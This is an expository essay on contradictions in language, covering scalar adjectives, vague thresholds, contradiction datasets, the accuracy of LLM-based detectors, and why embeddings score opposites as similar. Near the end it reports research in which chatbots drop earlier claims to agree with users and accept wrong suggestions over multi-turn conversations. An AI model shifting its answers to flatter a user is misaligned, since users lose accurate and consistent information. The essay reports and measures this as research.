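Each claim about a quantity needs only one range, not a separate entry for every claim it excludes. If the claims are all on a single scale and each range is unbroken, a program that compares them two at a time will also find any conflict among three or more. This works because if the range that starts highest overlaps the range that ends lowest, the degrees they share lie inside all the other ranges too. The claims about the ripe red blackberry can conflict only as a trio because they concern different properties and don't fit on one scale.

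Haruta and colleagues' program most closely resembles the test. It translates sentences into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, which returns "yes" if the premises entail the conclusion, "no" if they entail its denial, and "unknown" if it can show that neither follows. The prover doesn't need a specific height above which a person counts as tall, since the condition S < T is enough. In one problem, the premise is that one computer is as fast as another, and the conclusion is that it is slower. The expected answer is "no", although neither sentence contains a negation.

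The program solved all 22 problems about adjectives in a standard test collection and 94% of the 31 about comparatives. However, Haruta and colleagues supplied each sentence's grammatical analysis by hand and had developed the system partly to solve these problems. In *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers*, Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2020) automated the grammatical analysis, and their system scored 77% on a new set of 105 problems. BERT, a neural language model of the time, scored 55%, but current models are far stronger.

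The 2020 program uses a default comparison class and leaves the choice of a better one to future work. The refund to a foreign card requires that choice. The prover can work without numbers as long as both claims use the same comparison class. If they use different classes, S < T is no longer enough to decide whether the claims exclude each other, and someone has to find the thresholds.

*Modeling meaning* (2015) proposes a similar check in which words apply to a degree between 0 and 1. If no speed fits "slow and fast" to a high degree, say 0.95, the phrase may be a contradiction. A lower cutoff would let moderate speeds count as both slow and fast.

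### Words of different strength

People sometimes use "warm" and "hot" as if they excluded each other, though the words are not opposites. Suppose that a summer day counts as warm from 20 °C and hot from 30 °C. Every hot day is then also warm, so "It's hot out" is compatible with "It's warm out" and entails it. But someone who hears "It's warm out" may reasonably take it to mean "warm but not hot", because a speaker who thought it was hot would have used the stronger word. On that reading, "warm" covers only temperatures from 20 °C up to 30 °C, and the two statements conflict.

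Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. It isn't part of the word's meaning, since a speaker can say "It's warm, in fact it's hot" without taking anything back. *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* cites experiments in which gradable adjectives tended to produce the inference at low rates. Salman and Almor (2025), in a commentary with the same title, give the example of "content", which may suggest "not happy", and note that how often people draw the inference varies widely between word pairs.

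If a model calls a plan good in one conversation and excellent in another, it usually hasn't contradicted itself. The two answers differ in strength, and a detector that counts this as a conflict will produce many false alarms. The difference may still be worth reporting, particularly if the user asked the same question both times. Some pairs like this do conflict, though, so it isn't safe to treat them all as compatible. If a user asks whether a patient's risk is moderate or high, "moderate" rules out "high" because the question presents them as alternatives.

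Intensifiers change the threshold for applying an adjective. Van Rooij notes that "very tall" entails "tall", so "very" must narrow the range of degrees the adjective covers. If "quick" means 5 days or fewer, "very quick" might mean 2 or fewer. Since narrowing a range adds no degrees to it, adding "very" to either of two conflicting claims can't remove the conflict, but adding it to one of two compatible claims can create one. By contrast, "fairly" and "somewhat" have no agreed place on the scale. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) found that the language model Claude Haiku compressed the differences between ten intensity words when it converted them to numbers.

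The effect of an intensifier depends on the adjective. According to Kennedy and McNally, a pretty long rod is long, but a pretty straight rod is not straight, because "straight" applies only at the end of its scale and "pretty straight" means a little short of it. If they are right, "The rod is straight" and "The rod is pretty straight" conflict, while the same sentences with "long" do not. Readers who use "straight" loosely will disagree, so a detector should probably report this kind of conflict as weak.

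### Borderline cases and small steps

The examples so far have exact thresholds, which real words lack. *Vague gradable adjectives* gives the example of three coffees at $1.50, $9.25 and $20 a pound. The first isn't expensive and the last is, but it's hard to say whether the one in between is, and more information about the price wouldn't help. *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) similarly notes that two competent speakers can agree on a person's height but disagree about whether that person is tall.

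Suppose a model calls a $9.25 coffee expensive on Monday and reasonably priced on Tuesday. If it used the same threshold both times, the claims conflict. But it may have used slightly different thresholds, both of them acceptable. A good detector should probably treat this pair of claims more leniently than the same pair about a $20 coffee, where one of the claims is wrong.

One could add a third category for borderline cases, but van Rooij reports the standard objection that this would require a sharp line between the clearly expensive coffees and the borderline ones, which is no easier to find.

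The lack of sharp lines produces the sorites paradox, the best-known puzzle about vague words. A $10 cup of coffee is expensive. An expensive cup would still be expensive if it were one cent cheaper. Repeating that step a thousand times leads to the absurd conclusion that a free cup of coffee is expensive, even though each step seems acceptable.

A similar chain can carry a model from praise to condemnation. Suppose it rates an essay over a long conversation, and readers would associate its words with these marks out of 100:

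| Word | Marks |
|---|---|
| excellent | 85–100 |
| very good | 70–90 |
| good | 55–75 |
| fair | 40–60 |
| mediocre | 25–45 |
| poor | 0–30 |

Each word's range of marks overlaps with the next, so neighbouring words don't contradict each other. An essay with 87 marks could be called very good or excellent, and one with 28 marks mediocre or poor. But no essay is both excellent and poor. Even "excellent" and "good" don't overlap in this table, because its ranges reflect what a reader would infer from each word, including the scalar implicature that a "good" essay is not excellent.

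Two statements can each be compatible with a third and still conflict with each other. A program that compares each remark only with the previous one will therefore find no conflict in the conversation. A program that groups statements by linking any two that seem compatible makes a worse mistake, because it puts "excellent" and "poor" in the same group. The range test avoids both errors if it compares every remark with every other. It can't determine whether the model changed its mind for good reasons, which a reader would have to judge from the conversation.

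### When thresholds are uncertain

If nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, the test can return a probability that reflects uncertainty about what the words mean. The looser 2008 definition of contradiction instead uses the probability that two claims are both true, given what usually happens in the world.

Suppose a model calls a refund quick in one conversation and slow in another. In the first, the longest time that counts as quick, q, is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 days. In the second, the shortest time that counts as slow, s, is equally likely to be 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 days, whatever q is. The claims are compatible only if s is no greater than q. This holds for three of the 25 equally likely combinations: q = 7 with s = 7, q = 8 with s = 7, and q = 8 with s = 8.

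P(conflict) = P(q < s) = 1 − 3/25 = 0.88

If both claims came from the same conversation and used one standard, "slow" would have to start above "quick". The three exceptions could not occur, so the probability of conflict would be 1, even though each threshold would still be uncertain. That probability therefore depends heavily on whether the thresholds vary together. A detector that compares statements from separate conversations has to estimate whether they do, as well as the thresholds.

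The claims might be compatible in principle and still not both be true of this refund. If we know it took 8 days, both are true only if q is 8 and s is 7 or 8, which has a probability of 2/25.

Uncertain thresholds also make the sorites paradox less puzzling. *Vague gradable adjectives* suggests that the threshold for expensive coffee in Rome might lie anywhere from 2 to 4 euros. If every cent in that range is equally likely, a one-cent price cut has a 1/200 chance of crossing the threshold. Each step of the argument is then 99.5% likely to be correct, which explains why it sounds acceptable, but one of the 200 steps from 4 euros to 2 must fail.

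*Explaining vague language* (2024) uses an uncertain threshold to work out what a listener learns from a vague word. When someone is described as tall, greater heights become more probable relative to lesser ones, by an amount that depends on how likely each height is to reach the threshold. Likewise, with the distribution above, a 4-day refund certainly counts as quick and an 8-day refund does with probability 1/5, so hearing "quick" multiplies the odds of 4 days over 8 days by five.

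Kennedy describes a model by Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman that derives the distributions of thresholds from the comparison class and the assumption that speakers try to be informative. If "long" applied to 75% of nails, calling a nail long would tell the listener very little, and if it applied to only 1%, it would be too strong for most purposes. The most probable thresholds therefore lie between these extremes, somewhat above the average length.

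*Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* compares the predictions of models of this kind with human judgments and finds that they predict what people take a sentence to communicate better than whether people judge it true. A conflict detector mostly needs the truth judgments. The models do worse on these mainly because they get the distribution of thresholds wrong. The 0.88 above is only as reliable as the invented thresholds used to calculate it, and a detector using this method would need data on how people apply each word in each kind of context.

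Approximate numbers need similar treatment. "Around 20 people came" implies a range without stating its limits, unlike "between 15 and 25 people came". *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) treats the listener as uncertain about the width of the range and as assigning probabilities to different widths. On this account, "around 20 people came" conflicts with "26 people came" only with some probability.

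Fuzzy logic offers an alternative, in which claims are true to a degree between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Aristotelian Diagrams* (2024) defines the degree of contradiction between A and B as the degree to which "if A, then not B" holds. Suppose a refund is quick to degree 0.3 and slow to degree 0.4. The degree of contradiction is then 1 under one common rule for "if" (Łukasiewicz) and 0.7 under another (Kleene–Dienes). The number is hard to interpret because it depends on the choice of rule, which is unrelated to the refund. A probability has a definite meaning, even if it is hard to estimate.

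### Words with more than one scale

All of this assumes that a word has a single scale. "Tall" does, but "good", "intelligent" and "healthy" combine several. Kennedy discusses an argument by the linguist Timothy Grinsell about "healthy", which depends on blood pressure, weight and much else. If Kim is healthier than Lee because of lower blood pressure, and Lee is healthier than Pat because of a better weight, it doesn't follow that Kim is healthier than Pat. People who rank health this way may end up with no consistent order, and so no scale on which to mark a range.

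The opening pair has the same problem. One could measure outspokenness by how often the model volunteers its view when a controversial subject comes up. If "I am outspoken" requires at least 70% of occasions and "I keep my opinions to myself" allows at most 20%, the ranges don't overlap and the claims conflict. But being outspoken can also mean being blunt. A model that gives its opinion tactlessly, but on only one occasion in ten, is outspoken if judged by bluntness and keeps its opinions to itself if judged by frequency. Whether the two statements conflict then depends on how a reader weighs frequency against bluntness, and the words don't specify how to do that.

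## Contradictions collected from documents and from model output

Invented examples can show why two statements conflict, but they can't show how often such conflicts occur or how many of them software detects. To measure both, researchers have gathered contradictions from news reports and encyclopedias, inserted them into longer documents, and prompted language models to contradict themselves.

### Contradictions in real text

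De Marneffe and colleagues, who proposed the looser definition in 2008, also labelled contradictions in two collections of text. The first came from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, competitions that test whether programs can tell if a one-sentence hypothesis follows from a short passage. Only about one in ten of these passage-hypothesis pairs is a contradiction. For the second, they gathered 131 contradictory pairs from real sources, mostly Wikipedia, news reports and the files of a US defence research programme.

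The table groups the contradictions by cause and compares the 131 real pairs with the 80 contradictions in one of the RTE sets.

| Type | Example (shortened) | Real text | RTE set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / a deterrent to crime | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence / only judges can | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| Number | The explosion killed more than 50 / 28 are confirmed dead | 29.0% | 8.8% |
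| Factive or modal | The bombers had not managed to enter the embassy / they entered it | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 3.1% | 16.3% |
| Lexical | Bush called for troops to leave the Balkans / he cites such missions as a reason to stay the course | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| World knowledge | Microsoft Israel, one of the first foreign branches, dates from 1989 / Microsoft dates from 1989 | 13.0% | 27.5% |

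Factive contradictions depend on a verb that implies whether something happened. For example, "Bill forgot to take his wallet" conflicts with "Bill took his wallet". Lexical contradictions come from words and phrases that exclude each other without being standard opposites.

Negation accounts for only 23 of the 131 real contradictions. Some pairs of other types also contain a negative word, such as the embassy pair. Even if all nine factive and modal pairs did, the total would be about a quarter, so most real contradictions almost certainly contain no explicit negation.

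Antonyms cause only 12 of the real contradictions, while lexical contrasts cause 28. In one lexical contrast from *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, by de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, one report calls a man the amir of a militant group and another calls him a low-level militant. A dictionary of opposites wouldn't list that pair, so a program needs the information that an amir is a leader. "I am outspoken" and "I keep my opinions to myself" are also a lexical contrast.

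De Marneffe and colleagues explain that most of the real pairs arise because information changes as an event unfolds, as with a rising death toll, or because two parties see an event differently. Neither is a case of one speaker contradicting themselves, as a model does when its statements about itself conflict. Self-descriptions rarely contain death tolls, so the 38 pairs about numbers are worth leaving out. Of the other 93, negation causes 25%, antonyms 13% and lexical contrasts 30%, so the conclusion about negation still holds. People collecting contradictions by hand probably notice mismatched numbers and the word "not" more easily than subtle contrasts, so the true share of lexical contrasts is probably higher.

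Contradictions are also harder to detect without a negation. De Marneffe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Sanda Harabagiu and colleagues created contradictions by negating sentences, then paraphrased them to remove the negation. For example, "A hunger strike was not attempted" became "A hunger strike was called off". Their program was right on 76% of the negated sentences and 63% of the paraphrases. Guessing would score about 50%.

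### An early detector

De Marneffe and colleagues built their own program to find contradictions. It has four steps:

1. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of which words depend on which, recording for example that "Santer" is the subject of "succeeded".
2. The program aligns the two graphs, matching each word of the hypothesis with its closest counterpart in the passage, or with nothing.
3. It discards pairs that don't seem to describe the same event.
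4. It looks for mismatches between aligned words, such as a negation on only one side, a pair of opposites from a database or two incompatible numbers. It then combines these clues, using weights that the researchers set by hand, to decide whether to report a contradiction.

The third step keeps the program from reporting a contradiction between sentences about different things. One sentence in the test data gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles, and another gives the diameter of the moon Titan as 5,100 km. These sentences don't conflict, because they describe different moons. The program first checks whether the main word of the hypothesis has a counterpart in the passage, then whether the two sentences share enough of their noun phrases.

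The next table shows how these checks affect precision and recall on the RTE set that the researchers used for development. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the program reports.

| Same-event check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 32.9% |
| Main word | 61.4% | 32.9% |
| Main word and shared noun phrases | 61.9% | 31.7% |

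The checks removed a good number of false alarms and cost almost no real contradictions. But even with them, the program missed two-thirds of the contradictions in data that its designers had studied. On a new RTE test set, precision fell to 23% and recall to 19%. (The twelve systems entered in that year's competition did worse, with averages of 11% and 12%.)

Results varied greatly by type:

| Type | Found in development set | Found in new test set |
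|---|---|---|
| Negation | 5 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Number | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Antonym | 3 of 12 | 3 of 7 |
| Structure | 6 of 13 | 4 of 19 |
| Factive or modal | 1 of 4 | 1 of 10 |
| World knowledge | 4 of 22 | 1 of 12 |
| Lexical | 2 of 15 | 0 of 12 |

The numbers are small, but the program clearly failed on lexical contrasts. It had two databases of opposites, yet it also missed most of the contradictions that its designers had classed as antonyms. When it did report a conflict between two single-word antonyms, it was right 79% of the time.

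Most of the false alarms on the new test set came from rules about sentence structure. Two sentences with the same subject and verb but different objects seem to conflict, and such pairs did conflict 55% of the time in the development data. "The Channel Tunnel connects France and Japan" conflicts with a sentence describing the tunnel as running from England to France, because a tunnel has only two ends. But a sentence in which an agency buys food doesn't conflict with one in which a government buys food. The rule can't distinguish these cases without information about tunnels and purchases.

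The program would also have trouble with the opening pair, because it looks for conflict between aligned words, and "outspoken" has no obvious counterpart in "I keep my opinions to myself".

### Contradictions planted in documents

The RTE pairs put the two conflicting statements side by side, but in a long document or conversation, a detector has to find them first. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, tested language models on this task with news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles. They had GPT-4 pick statements from a document and write contradictions of them. A program then inserted a contradiction into the document or replaced the original statement with it, keeping only versions that still read fluently. Two annotators checked each result. The collection contains 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without one.

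In one test, Li and colleagues told a model that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five sentences most likely to reveal it. GPT-4 included the planted sentence 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice. Its success depended on the type of contradiction:

| Type | Example (shortened) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | All donors are aged 20 to 45 / Lisa, a donor, is 70 | 87.7% |
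| Negation | Zully donated her kidney / she never donated it | 85.1% |
| Content | She gave it to a stranger / to a close friend | 74.7% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married / Jane is Tom's sister | 72.0% |
| Factual | A road is in New York / in California | 66.7% |
| Opinion | A doctor called the project a breakthrough / said it had no impact | 61.4% |
| Cause | I slam the door / after that, the door opens | 55.6% |
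| Emotion | Rescuers searched for the boy worriedly / happily | 50.0% |

Conflicts involving numbers and negation were the easiest to detect, as they had been for the 2008 program on its development data. Conflicts of opinion and emotion, which most resemble conflicts between self-descriptions, were among the hardest. Li and colleagues suggest that models get more training in checking facts than in checking whether emotions are consistent. The kind of document may also contribute, since GPT-4 did worse on stories in general, and 40% of the stories contain a conflict of emotion, compared with 5% of the Wikipedia articles. Moods also change, so a reader who meets a worried rescuer and later a happy one may assume that something happened in between.

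GPT-4 did much worse when it was not told whether a document contained a contradiction. It answered yes for only 8% of the contradictory documents when given a yes-or-no question, but found the planted sentence in 36% of them when it also had to quote the evidence. On a sample of 75 contradictory documents, human readers found 27% of the planted sentences and GPT-4 found 35%.

The annotators who had verified the contradictions were different people from these readers and had an easier job, because Li and colleagues had highlighted the two conflicting statements for them. GPT-4 also did better with this kind of help, finding the second statement 77% of the time when it was given the other one. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the pair rather than in judging it. Tests of self-description can avoid this search, because the tester can ask about the same trait twice and compare the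 two answers directly.

### Later detectors on the same documents

The models in the 2023 tests are obsolete, but researchers still use the documents. For instance, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes them in its tests of automatic judges.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, observed that when a small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) reasons step by step about a document, its reasoning covers different sentences each time and so reaches different verdicts. They numbered the sentences and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering correctly and for covering more sentences in its reasoning. For Llama 3.1, the share of sentences covered rose from 25% after ordinary fine-tuning to 85%. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 62.7%, up from 52.1% for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning.

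When the model also had to locate the conflict, its accuracy was 51.1%, up from 38.5%. That is a large improvement, but a program that always answered "no" would score 49.6% by this measure, because it would be right about all the consistent documents. Chen and colleagues only had the equipment to test small models, so their results are weak evidence about larger ones.

In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, GPT-4o, by asking it directly, by taking a majority vote over several answers, and by having it review its first answer and revise it if it wasn't confident.

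| Method | Accuracy | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | Planted sentence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 68.0% | 76.3% | 39.9% | 53.6% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% | 78.7% | 29.7% | 55.6% |
| Self-review | 76.5% | 67.0% | 14.4% | 49.0% |

GPT-4o flagged far more of the contradictory documents than GPT-4 did, but it also raised many more false alarms. Some of these may be correct, because Li and colleagues took most of the consistent documents unchanged from their sources and assumed that they contained no contradictions, although long stories and news articles sometimes contain them.

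Tan and colleagues also proposed removing the sentences the model had flagged and asking again, until it found no more contradictions. This raised the share of planted sentences found to 63%, but the model quoted more than six sentences per document. When the model reviewed its list as a final step, the number quoted fell to just over two per document and the share found fell to 57%.

Finding every conflict is much harder than finding one. Tan and colleagues joined contradictory documents in pairs, so each new document had two planted sentences. With the majority vote, GPT-4o flagged 88% of these documents but found both planted sentences in only 5%.

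GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do considerably better. But a detector's usefulness also depends heavily on how common contradictions are. Half of the original documents contain one. If only 50 in 1,000 did, GPT-4o would flag about 34 of those 50 and about 137 of the 950 consistent documents, based on the self-review rates in the table. Four out of five alarms would then be false. De Marneffe and colleagues made their program cautious because they expected contradictions to be very rare in practice.

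### Contradictions with and without "not"

The 2008 program and GPT-4 were both good at finding negations, but negated sentences differ from other contradictions in many ways besides the "not". In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes (2026) compared the two more closely by contradicting the same claims in both ways. They took 235 claims from articles on syntax, such as that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with a subject in the absolutive case. A program made one false version of each claim by negating the verb, so that the Warlpiri verbs "do not combine" with an absolutive subject. Language models wrote the other, with instructions to avoid words like "no" and "not", and the researchers reviewed the results. In this version, the verbs all combine with a subject in the ergative case.

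GPT-5.2 then judged single statements as true or false. Its accuracy was 70.2% when the false statements were simple negations and 72.1% when they were the other contradictions. It correctly rejected 89% of the simple negations and 92% of the others, a difference of about eight statements out of 235. Catalán Gris and Gerdes didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. These results don't suggest that GPT-5.2 needs a "not" to recognise that a statement is wrong.

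The study is only indirect evidence about detecting conflicts, because GPT-5.2 saw one statement at a time and had to know some linguistics to judge it. Someone comparing two self-descriptions sees both statements and has no outside facts to check. GPT-5.2 was also biased towards answering "false", and rejected 48% of the true statements.

The study's difficult cases are more relevant. Catalán Gris and Gerdes note that many of their contradictions are, strictly speaking, contraries. Claims containing "usually", "some" or "may" were hard to contradict. GPT-5.2 accepted the false claim that "some" intransitive verbs in Samoan combine with an ergative subject, on the grounds that the language has optional ergative marking. When they gave it a claim that certain strategies in Spanish, English and German "appear related on a superficial level", it replied that the statement was too vague to falsify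 easily. Models often hedge this way when they describe themselves.

### Asking a model the same thing twice

None of these collections measures how often language models contradict themselves. *LegalWiz* (2025) describes existing collections as poorly suited to stress-testing systems that generate text. In 2023, Mündler and colleagues had worked directly with model output. They asked four models to write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects, then tried to get each model to contradict every sentence it had written.

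The main difficulty is keeping both sentences about the same thing. If the model continues the description, it may change topic, and if it rephrases its own sentence, it is unlikely to say anything different. Mündler and colleagues used a small program to break each sentence into a subject, a relation and an object. They gave the model the description up to that point, along with the subject and relation, and left the object blank. For example, the model had written "He was born on August 15, 1955". When asked for a new sentence that completed "He; was born; _", it wrote that he was born in 1960.

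GPT-4 contradicted 15.7% of its sentences in this way, ChatGPT 17.7%, Llama 2 19.0% and Vicuna, a small open model, 22.9%. The second sentence in each pair is a new attempt at the same point in the text, which an ordinary user would never see, so these rates don't measure how often sentences within a single answer conflict. They are closer to a measure of the models' uncertainty about facts, which fits the finding that both sentences were false in most of ChatGPT's contradictions. In a separate test on short factual questions, giving the models retrieved documents lowered the rate of detected contradictions from 18.2% to 12.7% for ChatGPT and from 38.0% to 21.5% for Llama 2.

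Mündler and colleagues then had each model judge ChatGPT's sentence pairs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna | 90.0% | 25.1% |

All four judges were usually right when they reported a contradiction, but the weaker ones missed most contradictions. ChatGPT found 83% of its own contradictions when shown both sentences, so a model can often recognise a conflict it has just produced. The results support the earlier point that judging a pair is easier than searching a document, though the sentences here were also shorter and mostly about plain facts.

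The fill-in-the-blank method works less well for traits. "Was born" requires a date or place, but the relation in "I am outspoken" is just "am". A model asked to complete "I; am; _" could therefore answer "a language model", which neither repeats nor contradicts "outspoken". A tester would have to specify the trait, for example by asking how readily the model shares its opinions. Mündler and colleagues also compared only sentences generated for the same position in a text, and left conflicts between different positions to future work.

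### Contradictory dialogues

Conversations contain more claims about the speaker than encyclopedia articles do. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled 12,387 short dialogues, 6,130 of which contain a contradiction. In one, a chatbot says it can't handle even mildly spicy dishes, but after the user praises spicy food, it says it eats spicy food almost every day. In another, the chatbot says it fears deep water and then calls scuba diving an unforgettable experience.

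The language models that Wen and colleagues tested identified between 34% and 64% of the dialogues correctly before fine-tuning on similar dialogues, and between 95% and 97% afterward.

The jump is less impressive than it looks because a model could score well by learning to recognise ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from two older datasets that Wen and colleagues assumed to be free of contradictions. The models probably learned something about contradictions too, because fine-tuning also improved their explanations. The share that closely matched the reference explanations rose from 11–43% to 80–87%, but ChatGPT wrote those references as well. A test on contradictory and consistent dialogues from the same source would separate the effect of recognising style from that of detecting contradictions.

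Explanations are useful because a model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 2 correctly reported a contradiction in the dialogue about spicy food, but its explanation was that the chatbot had recommended spicy dishes it couldn't eat itself, which is not a contradiction.

ChatGPT wrote these dialogues on request, so they don't show how often chatbots contradict themselves in real use, and Wen and colleagues knew of little research on the question. The pattern in their examples is plausible, though, with the chatbot giving up its first claim to agree with the user. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) measures something related in 17 models. It presents the possible answers to a medical question over several turns, rather than all at once, and records whether the model sticks with its choice. Spreading the answers out lowered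 the models' accuracy, and their ability to keep declining wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average. Models that had initially declined to answer accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%.

Anyone counting contradictions in conversations like these would have to separate acknowledged changes of position from unacknowledged ones, such as the chatbot's sudden claim to love spicy food.

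### Which conflicts get the label

The people who build a collection decide what counts as a contradiction, and some of their decisions are debatable. *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules* treats "A couple is playing with a little boy on the beach" and "A couple is playing with a dog on the beach" as contradictory, though a couple could play with both. It also produces contradictions automatically by replacing words with their antonyms, which turns "a young girl" into "a old girl". A detector trained on such pairs may learn to detect odd phrasing instead of contradictions.

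Planted contradictions can read well and still be unrepresentative, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't always resemble the mistakes people make. GPT-4 tended to change only a few words of a statement unless they asked it to rephrase. A person or model that contradicts itself by accident isn't editing an earlier sentence, so the two statements may share few words.

Agreement between annotators is often high. De Marneffe and colleagues compared their labels for one RTE set with those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found agreement of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mündler and colleagues report 0.83 and 0.89 for their annotators. But many of the conflicts in this material are clear, such as two different birth years, and agreement could be much lower for pairs like "quick" and "fairly slow".

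Milder conflicts of degree are likely to get the wrong label. In Li and colleagues' example of a conflicting opinion, a doctor's view of a project goes from "a breakthrough" to "no impact at all". If GPT-4 had instead changed "a breakthrough" to "a useful step", the annotators might well have judged the two compatible. When both annotators saw no contradiction in a document, Li and colleagues added it to the consistent half of the collection, so a detector that flagged the change would have been penalized for a false alarm.

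*RankJudge* is an exception because it plants contradictions of degree. It instructs models to shift qualifiers, change the emphasis of an earlier claim, or say something whose implications conflict with it, in different words and without an obvious reversal. This covers conflicts that most collections leave out, but an answer is labelled contradictory because the model was told to write a flawed one, so a judge that sees no contradiction may be right if the model changed too little.

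## Tests of embeddings: why opposite statements score as similar

In many tests, opposite statements have about as high a cosine similarity as statements that agree, and sometimes higher, because of the way neural networks learn embeddings. A program can compute the score for two statements almost instantly, but searching a long conversation for conflicts this way works only if conflicting statements score lower than agreeing ones.

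### How opposites come to have similar embeddings

The oldest way to build an embedding is to count how often a word appears near other words. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Near "water" | Near "weather" | Near "soup" | Near "burn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| cold | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| scalding | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The cosine similarity between "hot" and "cold" is 0.92, while the similarity between "hot" and "scalding" is 0.86. People describe weather as hot or cold but not as scalding, so "hot" shares more contexts with its opposite than with a word close to it in meaning. The column for "burn" separates "hot" from "cold", but the other three columns outweigh it.

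Neural networks learn from the same evidence without storing counts. A network starts with arbitrary numbers for each word and adjusts them to get better at predicting words from their surroundings. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, give the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Because the surrounding words are the same, training on these sentences moves the numbers for "hot" and "cold" in the same direction. After many such sentences, the two words have similar numbers.

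This closeness is partly justified. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) points out that opposites usually have a lot in common and differ mainly in one respect. Giants and dwarfs are both living beings that eat, walk and think, and the most obvious difference between them is height. A similarity score that covers all of these properties should be high for giants and dwarfs.

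### Two questions and one number

To find a conflict, a program has to work out whether two statements are about the same thing and, if so, whether both can be true. Cosine similarity gives a single number for both questions. "The refund was quick" should score high against "the refund was prompt" and low against "the soup is hot", but neither score works for "the refund was slow". If the score mostly reflects the subject, this pair looks like agreement, and retraining the embeddings to score it low makes the two statements look unrelated.

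One could try to use the whole range of the cosine, with 1 for agreement, 0 for unrelated statements and −1 for conflict. This works for a single pair of opposites but not for a large group of contraries such as colours. Suppose that n embeddings all have length 1 and that every two of them have the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. Since a squared length can't be negative,

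c ≥ −1/(n − 1)

With two colours, c can be as low as −1. The minimum rises to −0.5 with three colours and −0.1 with eleven, which is hard to tell apart from 0. So the more contraries a statement has, the harder they are to tell apart from unrelated statements.

Cosine similarity also gives the same score whichever statement comes first. That suits contradiction, which is symmetric, but not entailment. "Scarlet" entails "red" but not the other way round, and the score can't show which inference is valid.

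### Tests on single words

Mohammad and colleagues tested the explanation before neural embeddings became common. They took 1,358 pairs of opposites from WordNet and matched each with a pair of synonyms and a random pair. They then scored how similar the two words' contexts were in each pair, using Lin's 1998 measure instead of cosine similarity. On average, opposites had more similar contexts (0.064) than synonyms (0.056) or random pairs (0.036). Scores varied so much within each group that a single pair's score was little help in telling synonyms from opposites.

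More recent embeddings have the same weakness. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared pairs of synonyms with pairs of antonyms in several old and new embedding models and found similar distributions of cosine similarity for both. Shuffling the words into random pairs changed the distribution noticeably, which suggests that cosine similarity reflects whether two words are related but not how.

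Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, met this problem while building a graph of Turkish synonyms from about 15 million terms. They trained an embedding model on Turkish synonyms, then retrieved each term's closest neighbours and kept every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.70. This gave about 1.3 billion candidate pairs, some of them antonyms. Tosun and colleagues report that even a cutoff of 0.85 often lets antonyms through, so they filtered the pairs with a separate classifier instead, and after a further check 520 million remained. The discarded pairs also include words that merely belong to the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", and there is no separate count of the antonyms, so the project is good evidence that antonyms can score as similar but doesn't show how often they do.

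The graph also had a chaining problem. "Hot" is close to "spicy", the Turkish word for "spicy" also means "pain", and "pain" is linked to "sadness" and then "depression". To prevent such chains, Tosun and colleagues let a term join a group only if it is a synonym of more than 51% of the members. This would also stop the chain from "excellent" to "poor" described earlier. "Good" overlaps with "very good" but not with "excellent", so it couldn't join a group of those two. But the rule would then separate "good" from "very good", although an essay can be both. Each word of degree overlaps with the next, so no division into separate groups preserves all the overlaps.

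### Tests on whole sentences

A sentence gives the network more information than a single word, but it also contains more material unrelated to the conflict. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) used a long sentence from US federal regulations, which says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the negated version scored as more similar than the mild rewording.

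This example tests only one sentence on one embedding model, SONAR. It also isn't quite a contradiction, since funding that may be available may also not be available if nobody has decided yet. Still, the result is a bad sign for anyone who wants to set a cutoff, because "very well" only makes the funding sound more likely, yet it moved the embedding further than "not" did.

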